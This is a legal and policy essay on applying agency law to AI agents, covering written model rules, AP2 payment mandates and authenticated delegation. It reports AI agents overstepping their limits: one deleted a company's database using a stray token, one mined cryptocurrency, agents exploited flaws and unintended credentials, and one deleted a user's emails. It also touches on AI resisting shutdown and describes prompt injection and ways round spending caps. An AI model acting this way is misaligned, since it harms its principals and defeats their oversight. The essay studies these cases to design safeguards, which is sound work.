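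Neither document sets a spending limit, so the principal has to set one. Both deal with gathering resources. OpenAI bars its models from adopting goals of their own, such as accumulating computing power, data or credentials, and Anthropic asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways. A rule about a model's own goals is hard to apply to ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency, for the same reason § 8.05 was. Nobody could establish what ROME's goals were or whether it had any. The rule on scope is easier to apply because none of ROME's tasks called for mining.

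OpenAI also commits to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. This restrains OpenAI, but it doesn't obviously restrain a booking company that tells the model to promote sponsored flights, because that company ranks above the user in the chain of command. Anthropic's rule against using Claude against users is closer to a duty of loyalty, but it still takes judgement to decide whether recommending a flight at twice the price breaks that rule.

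Both companies also want their models to refuse more than a human agent must. Section 8.09 releases the agent only from unlawful instructions. OpenAI's models should obey developers and users except in certain categories of harmful request, which include some lawful requests, such as those for self-harm instructions.

The duty to account has no real equivalent in either document. Both say the model should be honest about what it has done, but neither requires it to keep books or to hold one client's money apart from another's. The constitution also says that, above almost everything else, Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Agency law has no such priority. An employee has to accept dismissal, but her employer cannot require her to let it change her values.

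Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to report the differences, for instance in the system cards it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses (100 per million). That figure covers only a few kinds of misconduct that Anthropic's own monitors caught, and doesn't measure how often Claude overspends or fails to ask first.

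### What the user signs

A payment mandate works even when the model doesn't follow its rules, because someone else's software enforces the mandate. Google announced the best-developed version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement of the transfer to 28 April. The FIDO Alliance plans to develop AP2 together with Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard designed with Google to work alongside AP2.

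AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* considers it infeasible at present to prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text in a web page or message overrides a model's instructions. It therefore treats every language model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker and requires all checks to run in ordinary, predictable code.

The user signs a checkout mandate, which covers what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. If she is present when the agent finishes shopping, she sees the final basket and signs for exactly that. If she wants the agent to buy in her absence, she signs "open" mandates containing limits, and the agent later completes them for a particular purchase. One example in the documentation is buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100.

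In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AI agent first drafts the open mandates based on its understanding of the task. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, then shows them to the user, who confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs them. The signed mandates specify the AI agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without that key.

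The agent then fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed list of the items and prices. The agent completes both mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. It sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and the payment limits, then releases a payment token for this purchase. The payment network may make the same checks.

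The shop receives the token and the checkout mandate. It checks that the basket hasn't changed and that the items fall within the user's limits. Its payment processor uses a hash to confirm that the payment belongs to this basket. The hash is a short code computed from the shop's signed list, and it would change if anyone altered the list. The shop and the processor then send back signed receipts, whether they accepted or refused the purchase.

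The limits can cover the items and their quantity, the shops, the payment card, the amount, the dates and, for repeated purchases, the total budget. In one example in the documentation, the mandate lets an AI agent buy one pair of a particular gold trainer from one shop for up to $200, and expires after an hour. The agent buys a pair for $199.

### The laptop order under a mandate

Suppose the manager from the earlier example signs mandates to buy 20 laptops by Friday for under $8,000 on the company card, choosing from three listed models and two shops. If the AI agent tries to buy 25 for $9,000, the shop's software rejects the quantity and the wallet rejects the amount. An order for $7,990 of office chairs would get past an $8,000 card limit, but it fails here because chairs aren't on the list. A payment to a stranger for "restocking services" also fails.

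The mandate also changes the shop's legal position. A human buyer could bind the company to 25 laptops because the shop never saw her instructions, but a shop that has received a signed mandate for 20 could hardly claim to believe that the agent had authority to buy 25. The shop still need not learn the company's maximum price, because that limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment companies. This helps a buyer who hopes to pay less than the maximum.

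Software handles implied authority much less well than people do. The limit on items requires the basket to match the list exactly, so the whole order would fail if it included $45 of cables or if the shop had only 19 laptops in stock. The $150 delivery charge probably passes if the shop adds it to the total, but fails if the shop lists it as a separate item. A human buyer would decide these questions by asking what her employer wanted.

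Under the protocol, if the shop's software can't determine whether a limit has been met, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket herself, much as the laptop buyer who is unsure about the cables can telephone the office. The software must also treat any type of limit it doesn't recognise as unmet. But these checks only concern the limits, so they don't catch a confident mistake that the AI agent makes within them.

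The mandate still allows purchases that call for judgment. The agent could pay $7,990 when the other listed shop charges $7,000 for the same machines. It could choose the more expensive shop because the agent's provider earns a commission there, or accept a $300 voucher without mentioning it. If the company cancels the 20 new posts on Wednesday, the mandate still works on Thursday unless somebody revokes it. Under § 3.09, though, a human buyer's authority would probably have ended by then.

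According to AP2, prompt injection may lead an agent to make a poor purchase, but the limits cap the damage. That is a reasonable answer in this case, because the company would overpay by about $1,000 for laptops it had said it would accept, which is much less harmful than losing its database.

The agent could exceed the $8,000 cap by using one mandate twice, ordering 20 laptops from each shop and spending $14,990. The protocol prohibits this but makes the shopping software responsible for preventing it, even though it otherwise treats parts of that software as potential attackers. The wallet and the payment companies may reject the second order but don't have to. A company that relies on the cap should find out whether its wallet provider rejects such orders.

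The outcome also depends on the mandate's contents, and the AI agent writes the first draft. If it has misunderstood the task, the manager has to notice before she signs. The protocol doesn't require an open mandate to contain any particular limit, so a hurried manager could sign one with almost no limits. The units are also easy to get wrong. The documentation defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so $8,000 is written as 800,000, but its example uses 100.50, which looks like dollars.

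A single company may also fill several or all of the protocol's roles. The provider of the AI agent could run the screen where the user gives consent, hold the key that signs her mandates and operate the wallet that checks them. It must keep that key away from the model, which protects the user against a misbehaving model but much less against a provider seeking a commission.

After the purchase, the two mandates and their receipts together record what the user approved, what the agent bought and what the shop charged. This is a better account than most human buyers give under § 8.12, because it includes the instruction as well as the payment, though it omits the $7,000 offer that the agent passed over. AP2 sets out how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves others to decide how long to keep them and who bears the loss.

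### Authenticated delegation

An AI agent can take or use many things without buying them. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a more general system for showing whom an AI agent works for and what it may do. They build it on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log into one website with an account from another.

South and colleagues' system uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the AI agent. The user issues the third, a delegation token, which ties the other two together and states what the agent may do and until when. A website that receives the tokens can check them, and the user can withdraw the delegation. They also suggest using software to translate people's ordinary-language instructions into the definite permissions computers need, with a human able to review the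 result.

If the laptop buyer's replacement logs into a wholesaler's site this way, the wholesaler learns that it is dealing with an AI agent and which company sent it. The delegation might let the agent view prices and place orders, but not change the delivery address. Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping software to identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Authenticated delegation would have shown Amazon that the software had a customer's consent, but it would not have settled whether Amazon had to let the software in.

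A written delegation might have saved PocketOS's database if the hosting company had offered a permission narrow enough for the staging task and had stopped accepting the old kind of token, which works for whoever finds it. Otherwise the AI agent could have ignored the delegation and done what it did, which was to use a token from an unrelated file.

### Duties, rules and checks compared

| Duty of a legal agent | Written rule for models | Technical check | Remaining gap |
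|---|---|---|---|
| Act only within actual authority (§ 8.09) | Stay within the agreed scope | Shop and wallet compare the order with signed limits | Limits nobody wrote down, and most actions other than payments |
| Read instructions reasonably (§ 2.02) | Fill in details, control side effects, pause before destructive steps | Shop can send an unclear order back to the user | Sensible extras fail and bad bargains pass |
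| Appoint subagents only with authority (§ 3.15) | Give other agents no broader scope | Mandate works only with the named agent's key | AP2 does not yet cover delegation between agents |
| Stop when the principal would no longer agree (§ 3.09) | Scope lapses unless renewed | Expiry date, withdrawal by the user | Plans that change before either happens |
| Take no benefit without consent (§§ 8.02–8.06) | Serve the user, not the provider's revenue | List of approved shops | Commissions from approved shops |
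| Pass on material facts (§ 8.11) | Be honest about actions and side effects | Signed receipts | Better offers the agent passed over |
| Keep property separate and account for it (§ 8.12) | No bookkeeping rule | Linked mandates and receipts | Computing time, copied data, payments outside the system |

Technical checks are strongest where the principal can state the duty as a number, a name or a date. Loyalty is the hardest duty to check, because an agent can buy disloyally while staying within every limit in the mandate.

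### Interfaces as discipline

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about technical limits in general. They argue that the interfaces between programs restrain software more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit, which doesn't deter it. An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed format in which one program can make requests of another. A request that doesn't fit the format, or that the other program refuses, has no effect.

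A language model on its own only produces text. To find out the temperature in Atlanta, it needs its developers to tell it that a weather tool exists and how to word a request. Other software then picks the request out of the model's text, runs it and returns the answer. Buying a phonograph works the same way, except that the shop's system also has to accept the order and the bank's has to approve the payment. A human agent can misbehave despite fearing a lawsuit, but on this view an AI agent can't make a purchase that the other systems reject.

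Desai and Riedl base one hypothetical on a real case in which two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a book about flies to about $24 million on Amazon. A historian asks an AI agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book at $24 million and tries to buy it. Her card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, and the agent reports that the purchase failed. Desai and Riedl add that banks can alert customers to large payments and reverse disputed ones, and that shops and banks can shut out a provider whose agents cause too many disputed payments.

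In the example, the card company stopped an absurd purchase because the historian couldn't pay, without knowing whether she wanted the book. If the book had cost $9,000 and her credit limit had been $10,000, the payment would have gone through, and she might have been nearly as horrified. The company card had the same fault when the buyer spent $9,000 on laptops. Payment mandates improve on this because the wallet checks the limit the principal set. This supports Desai and Riedl's argument, as long as somebody builds and uses such a check.

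The claim that an AI agent needs the seller's cooperation is harder to defend. Perplexity's Assistant could shop on Amazon despite Amazon's objections because it used the same web pages as human customers and didn't need an interface built for software. Any shop that sells through a website has this problem, because it can't easily block AI agents without also inconveniencing its customers.

The argument is weakest for an AI agent that operates a whole computer. Desai and Riedl discuss one such agent, OpenClaw, in a footnote. It runs on the user's own machine and can use her email, browser and terminal, a window that runs typed commands. Through the terminal it can do anything she could do there, including deleting files and writing new programs. Desai and Riedl accept that each added connection increases the risk of a mistake, and cite the case of a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw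 agent ignored her instructions and deleted her emails. A terminal is also an interface, but it accepts almost any command, so it barely restrains the agent.

Broad credentials have a similar effect even when the interface is narrow. The hosting company's API worked as designed when it deleted PocketOS's database. At Hugging Face, the agents also exploited software flaws and used credentials that nobody had meant them to have. An interface restrains an AI agent only as far as it checks for the principal's limits and the agent cannot bypass it.

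This also applies to payment mandates. The wallet releases a payment token only after checking the mandate, but an AI agent that controls a browser with the company's card number saved in it can pay at an ordinary checkout page without presenting a mandate. A company that wants to enforce the $8,000 limit has to remove the saved card from the browser first.

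## Where the comparison with a human agent fails

A wallet can check a spending limit whether or not the software that sends the order has legal duties. Under the Restatement, the software has none. Kolt quotes comment e to § 1.04, under which a program cannot be a principal or an agent at common law: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

The comment dates from 2006, and the words "at present" allow for a different rule later. Kolt notes that the comment cites only one article, from 2000, and none of the earlier work that took the opposite view. In 1997, for instance, John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human agent if a business uses it like one.

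DeMott defended this position in her 2026 article. According to Mik, she argues that software is not a person who can agree to act for someone and has no assets to pay for the losses an agent may cause.

According to Kolt, DeMott compared AI agents to a typewriter, a calculator and a fax machine in 2006. The comparison no longer fits well, since an AI agent that fails to connect may search for somebody else's password, which a fax machine cannot do. But her conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. The law in some places treats rivers as persons even though they cannot plan, so the ability to plan cannot be what makes something a legal person. According to Mik, legislatures decide who counts as one.

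### Three claims about agency law

People who apply agency law to AI often disagree because they are defending different claims. Some believe that software can be a legal agent. Others want people to be held responsible for software as if it were their agent, whether or not it is one. A third group wants designers to build an agent's duties into the software, and cares little what courts call it.

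Samir Chopra and Laurence White defend treating software as a legal agent in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). According to Kolt, they suggest that it could be a "constructive agent", the legal term for something that courts treat as an agent although it doesn't meet the definition. The case for this would get stronger as the software became more autonomous. Desai and Riedl report that Chopra and White expect the law will eventually need to grant such software legal personhood.

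Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, has a good argument for their side. Agency law already assumes that an agent is intelligent, has some discretion, and may do something the principal did not want. Ordinary tools are not like this, so nobody asks whether a tool read its instructions reasonably. That was the central question about the AI agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* also treats the problem as the familiar one of employees who don't do what their employer expects, and proposes updating agency law over time to cover AI.

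Kolt uses agency law to diagnose what can go wrong, without asking whether that law applies to software. Desai and Riedl treat it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can meet in their own way, for instance through the interfaces between programs. They criticise Kolt for testing only the common law's methods of enforcement, for proposing remedies too general to build, and for neglecting third parties who make contracts with an agent. The last criticism is fair, because Kolt discusses harm to outsiders but not a shop's need to know whether an order is valid.

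*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that the comparison may give consumers four misconceptions: that a user's AI agent is her legal agent, that it is more loyal than a person because it has no self-interest, that applying agency law would make it loyal, and that it owes her the fiduciary duties a human agent would. A user who believed any of these might trust the software with more money or access than she should.

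Simon Chesterman objects in *We, the Robots?* (2021), in a passage Kolt also quotes, that agency law stops being useful "at precisely the point where AI speed, autonomy, and opacity become most problematic". He reasons that a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. That is broadly true of contracts but too strong for wrongs such as negligence. The London bus company, for example, could be liable for its driver's racing even though it had forbidden it. Chesterman's point holds better for § 7.07, because it is doubtful that software acting on its own can commit the wrong the section requires.

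### Consent

A model can generate the words "I'll take care of it", but it cannot make the legal agreement that § 1.01 requires.

Chopra and White's constructive agency would remove the need for the agreement, but a limit on what an AI agent may take doesn't depend on one. A passer-by who finds the company's payment card on the pavement has never agreed to act for the company and is not its agent, but he still may not buy anything with the card, because the money isn't his. An employee who carries the same card is under the same prohibition, except for the one purchase her employer allows. In return for that permission, she takes on extra duties, such as reporting a cheaper offer.

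Without consent, those extra duties have no legal basis, but the prohibition remains. A company can therefore say that its AI agent may use $8,000 for laptops and nothing else, without pretending that the software has promised anything. If the company also wants to hear about cheaper offers, it has to design the software to report them or get the provider, which can make promises, to promise that it will.

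### Assets and penalties

Damages do not deter software the way they deter an employee. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt quotes, write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." The threat of losing a job, a licence, a reputation or liberty also does not deter a model by default.

The difference between human and AI agents is smaller than it looks when it comes to compensation. An engineer who deletes her company's database can rarely pay for the damage either, and a customer harmed by the deletion will usually sue the company. Agency law has always relied on principals with money. Unlike software, however, the engineer has a career to protect.

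A legislature could give software money of its own, but according to Kolt, Matthew Oliver points out the irony of designing software to care about that money. Agency law exists largely because agents care about their own resources, and an AI agent that cared about its own would have a reason to keep the $300 voucher. Kolt sees a similar danger in software that values its freedom, since it would have a reason to resist being switched off.

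Making an AI agent a legal person could shield its provider from liability for the damage it causes. Suppose a provider registers an agent as a person, gives it $10,000, and the agent causes $250,000 of damage. If the law holds only the agent responsible, the victim collects $10,000 and the provider owes nothing more. Desai and Riedl warn that personhood could create liability shields of this kind.

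Defenders of personhood can point out that the law manages to control companies, which have no feelings either. It does so through people, according to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. She concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real issue is enforcement.

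Training is the nearest thing software has to a penalty, but Lemley and Casey observe that a legal penalty deters a robot only if somebody builds its cost into the algorithm. The developer needs a reason to do that, which is an argument for making the developer pay when the software causes harm. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

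That test is easy to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI built the agents, ran them and can afford to pay. It is less decisive for PocketOS, because one company had trained the model, another had built the coding tool, and PocketOS itself had left a powerful token in a file. In general, a principal that gives an AI agent money or access should not count on recovering anything from the agent. The principal needs a limit that works before the money is lost, and a company or an insurer that will pay if the limit fails.

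### Overreaching for the principal's benefit

The duty of loyalty is aimed at agents who are tempted to serve their own interests. In 2000, Margaret Jane Radin wrote, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that computers "do not embezzle" and that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own". Kolt calls the evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest limited but growing. Even ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency, had nowhere of its own to keep the coins.

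AI agents can also take too much while trying to do exactly what their users asked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a common pattern in which people omit something they care about from a system's objective. The system may then push that thing to an extreme to do better on the rest. Kolt's running example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

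Suppose the agent borrows another $400,000 in her name and rents a thousand servers to watch competitors' prices. It keeps nothing for itself and, so far as it intends anything, intends all the profit for her. Because the agent has made no secret gain, the no-profit rule gives her nothing to recover.

Loyalty has a second function that fits this case better. According to a comment to § 8.01, the fiduciary principle spares the principal from attaching every qualification and prohibition to her instructions. A loyal agent would understand that someone who offers $100,000 has probably not agreed to owe four times as much. This helps because nobody can list everything an AI agent should refrain from doing. But it amounts to a rule about reading instructions sensibly, which § 2.02 already contains.

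An agent's loyalty to its user also doesn't protect strangers. If the agent takes computing power from another company to earn the user's million, it has been completely loyal to her. *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the phrase "AI henchmen" from O'Keefe and colleagues for software that obeys its user even when the order is illegal or harmful. More loyalty to the user would make this problem worse, so the limit on taking other people's resources has to come from their property rights.

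Kolt adds that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, misled Jake Moffatt about his refund without having any conflict of interest. A rule against disloyalty does little about such mistakes, but a cap on the loss from a single mistake works whatever its cause.

### Reasonable belief

The test of reasonable belief in § 2.01 is hard to apply to software. Kolt considers it an open scientific question what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately. The reasoning a model writes before it acts may not reflect what produced the action.

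Courts can avoid much of this difficulty. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, as Kolt describes their work, argue that the law can use objective standards and ascribed intentions to hold people liable for software that has no intentions. A court would then ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood. This test was enough to judge the PocketOS deletion without establishing what the model believed.

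No person is in quite the same position as an AI agent, which may read a 500-page contract in seconds and yet lose track of an instruction from the same morning. It may also obey hidden text on a web page that a human reader would ignore. A court that compares the agent with an imagined human reader therefore has to decide whether to assume that the reader has read all 500 pages.

Section 8.08 of the Restatement requires an agent to act with the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills it has. An agent that can read the whole contract should therefore act as though it had. Kolt worries that a higher standard for specialised software would discourage large developers from making it and leave the work to smaller, less careful companies. That could happen, but surgeons also face a higher standard, and their profession survives because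 patients pay for the skill.

Ayres and Balkin suggest that, at a minimum, people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Under that standard, if an ordinary buyer would have recognized a message as fraudulent, a company could not excuse the payment on the grounds that its software is easy to deceive.

Under this standard, an AI agent that finds a credential would have authority to use it only if a careful person who had read everything the agent could readily read would think the principal wanted the agent to use it. At PocketOS, that reading would have included the hosting company's documentation, which the agent did not check.

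### What the principal learns through its agent

When a human agent learns something that matters to her job, the law generally treats her principal as knowing it too. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by having employees receive bad news and then claiming that it didn't know.

DeMott uses the doctrine of imputation to show how awkward it would be to make software a legal agent. As Mik explains the problem, the people who develop or deploy an AI agent might count as knowing every material fact that it could reach, process or infer. DeMott also sees an advantage in imputation, which could "simplify litigation" because an injured person would not need to prove what went on inside an opaque system. Mik is more doubtful, because the doctrine developed for human memories and nobody can easily extract a fact from a neural network's weights,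 the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The doctrine already provides part of the answer, since it covers only facts material to the agent's duties. It would also help to distinguish what a model was trained on from what an AI agent read during the job. Suppose the shop's page for one of the laptops warns that the battery may catch fire. A human buyer who read that page would have put her company on notice. If the AI agent's log shows that it loaded the same page, the company has little ground to object to being treated the same way.

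An old forum post about the battery that was in the model's training data is different. Nobody at the company chose the post, saw it or could have looked it up in the model. Imputing knowledge of it to the company would make the company responsible for knowing nearly everything ever published about laptops.

If a rule relied on logs, companies would be tempted to keep none. A court could respond by making the company show what its software had read, as courts already do with an agent who admits receiving money but has no accounts.

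Imputed knowledge could matter a great deal for access to other people's systems. Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. If an AI agent loads a page saying that a shop has withdrawn permission, its user might be treated as having been told, even if she never saw the page. That seems fair when the user is a business and the dispute is about money, since the business chose to let software read its correspondence. It would be harsh to convict a shopper of a crime on the same basis, and a statute that punishes intentional access should require more than imputed knowledge.

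### One system and several principals

A human agent normally knows whom she works for. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that it is rarely so clear whom an AI agent works for. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. All of them influence what the AI agent does, so it cannot give the user undivided loyalty.

This is partly right, but it treats two kinds of influence alike. A provider's rule against forging documents limits what the software will do for its user, but it doesn't put anyone else's profit ahead of hers. A human lawyer who refuses to forge a document isn't being disloyal to her client either. An instruction to favour certain shops does put someone else's profit first, and only this kind of influence creates the conflict that fiduciary law is meant to prevent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic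 Artificial Intelligence* points out that a developer can favour shops through the tools it connects to a shopping agent, as well as through hidden instructions.

Human agency also often involves organisations, intermediaries and subagents, as a related preprint, *AI Agents are not ready*, concedes. The law handles this by treating each link in the chain as a separate pair of principal and agent. The same method works reasonably well for AI, provided that the links are between people and companies. *Agents Aren't Agents* imagines a literary agency called LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent and owes her an agent's duties, so she need not work out what the software owes to whom.

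In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one rejected him. Workday was not the employer, but the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, so its liability could depend on whether it was acting as one.

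In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday was the employers' agent. He alleged that the employers had handed over part of the traditional work of hiring, because the software rejected some applicants and recommended others. The maker of an ordinary spreadsheet does not take over that work. In May 2025, she let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools had discriminated.

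The alleged agent in *Mobley* is the company that sells the software, so nobody had to argue that a program can consent or own property. But the ruling interprets "agent" in anti-discrimination law, and Kleinberger advises asking what someone is an agent *for*. A vendor may be the employer's agent for a discrimination claim without owing the employer every duty in the Restatement. If it does owe those duties, § 8.05 would bar it from using the employer's confidential information for its own purposes, such as training a product for other customers, without the employer's consent.

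The provider of a shopping agent is harder to classify under agency law, because it may serve both the shop that deploys the software and the person who uses it. Kolt doubts that a popular AI system could get informed consent from all its principals, who might number in the millions. But each user has to consent only to a conflict of interest in her own purchase.

### Copies and speed

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. Kolt quotes this warning as an early statement of a problem that AI agents now present. AI agents are also easy to copy, and a provider can run as many copies of one system as its computers can handle.

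Suppose a supervisor can check one action a minute. In an eight-hour day she checks 480. A hundred copies of an AI agent that each act once a minute take 48,000 actions in that time, so she checks 1% of them. If she had to approve every action, the company would gain almost nothing from having 100 copies instead of one.

A large bank also employs more tellers than anyone could watch, so it limits the cash in each drawer, counts the drawers at night and investigates the ones that don't balance. Software is easier to check because it can automatically record everything it does. A company can also delay the software's actions, as PocketOS's host now does by holding every deletion for 48 hours.

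Bank tellers make different mistakes from one another, but copies of one AI model tend to share weaknesses, so a message that deceives one copy may well deceive the others at about the same time. A bank that can absorb the loss of a few cash drawers may not survive losing all of them at once.

Copying an agent also means that a spending limit on each copy doesn't limit their total spending. If a company passes its laptop order to 50 copies by mistake, its instruction still authorises only one purchase for under $8,000. But each copy sees only its own order, and if the card limit applies to each payment separately, all 50 will be approved, for up to $400,000. The limit has to apply to the copies' combined spending, and something outside them has to keep the running total. Limits on computing time and on the number of records the copies may open have to work the same way.

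### Which objections defeat which claim

The objections do very different damage depending on what somebody wants agency law for.

| Objection | Software is a legal agent | People answer for it as if it were | Designers copy the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot consent | Defeats the claim under § 1.01 | No damage, since people can consent | No damage |
| It has no assets and fears no penalty | Defeats the claim unless a legislature intervenes | Helps the claim, since somebody else must pay | Designers cannot rely on deterrence |
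| It has no clear private interest | Makes the loyalty rules hard to apply | Little damage where a company profits | Limits on the task matter more than loyalty |
| Its beliefs are uncertain | Makes actual authority hard to apply | Courts can use an objective standard | Designers can test conduct instead |
| Its "knowledge" has no clear boundary | Makes agency status risky for principals | Courts would have to limit what they impute | No damage |
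| It serves several parties | Leaves the principal unclear | Courts must identify each relationship | Serious, since designers must choose whom it serves |
| Copies outrun supervision | Little bearing on legal status | Careful supervision is harder to define | Serious, since limits must cover all the copies |

Calling software a subagent does not make it a legal agent. On that theory, LitAI would be the author's agent and its software would be LitAI's subagent. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put her interests ahead of LitAI's. The software can't pay her, and its developer's instructions can override hers. The remaining plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

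Holding people liable for software as if it were their agent is a much stronger idea, but Oliver identifies a weakness in it. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much the principal controls the agent. If courts applied that test carelessly to AI, an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its software less. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper on the related question of whether a developer, deployer or user can blame the machine's autonomy. California's AB 316 already bars that excuse, and § 7.05 makes careless supervision a ground for liability in itself.

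There is also a case for treating people as principals only some of the time. *Acting with AI* (2026) divides harm by AI agents into cases where a person used the software only as a tool, cases where the two planned together, and cases where the software strayed on its own. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings would still govern the first category. For the second, the paper draws on the test for independent contractors, which is based on who controlled the work. This seems more accurate than one rule for everything, but the categories will be hard to separate in practice. PocketOS's AI agent began with a routine task from the company and ended by deleting the database, and there was no clear point at which it stopped being a tool.

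Mik objects that apparent authority is redundant for a tool. That objection is weaker when an AI agent has discretion, because agency law has developed ways to determine what the principal authorised and what an outsider could reasonably believe. A court can apply them and still hold a person liable.

Copying an agent's duties into software does not depend on the software's legal status. An engineer can make a program stop spending at $8,000 without deciding whether it has agreed to the limit. The hard part is choosing what to copy. Human agents' duties assume, among other things, that people act slowly enough to be questioned and have something to lose. Desai and Riedl's approach handles this better than copying the duties literally would, because it starts from the harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, and leaves the engineer to work out how to prevent it.

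A duty written into an agent's code is still not a legal duty, as *Agents Aren't Agents* points out. If a provider designs its shopping agent to prefer the user's interests and the agent picks the $450 seller anyway, she cannot sue the agent for disloyalty. She needs a claim against the provider, whose terms of service may require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap what she can recover. A provider that advertises a loyal agent should be liable for disloyalty as a human agent would be, at least for purchases the AI agent makes with her money.
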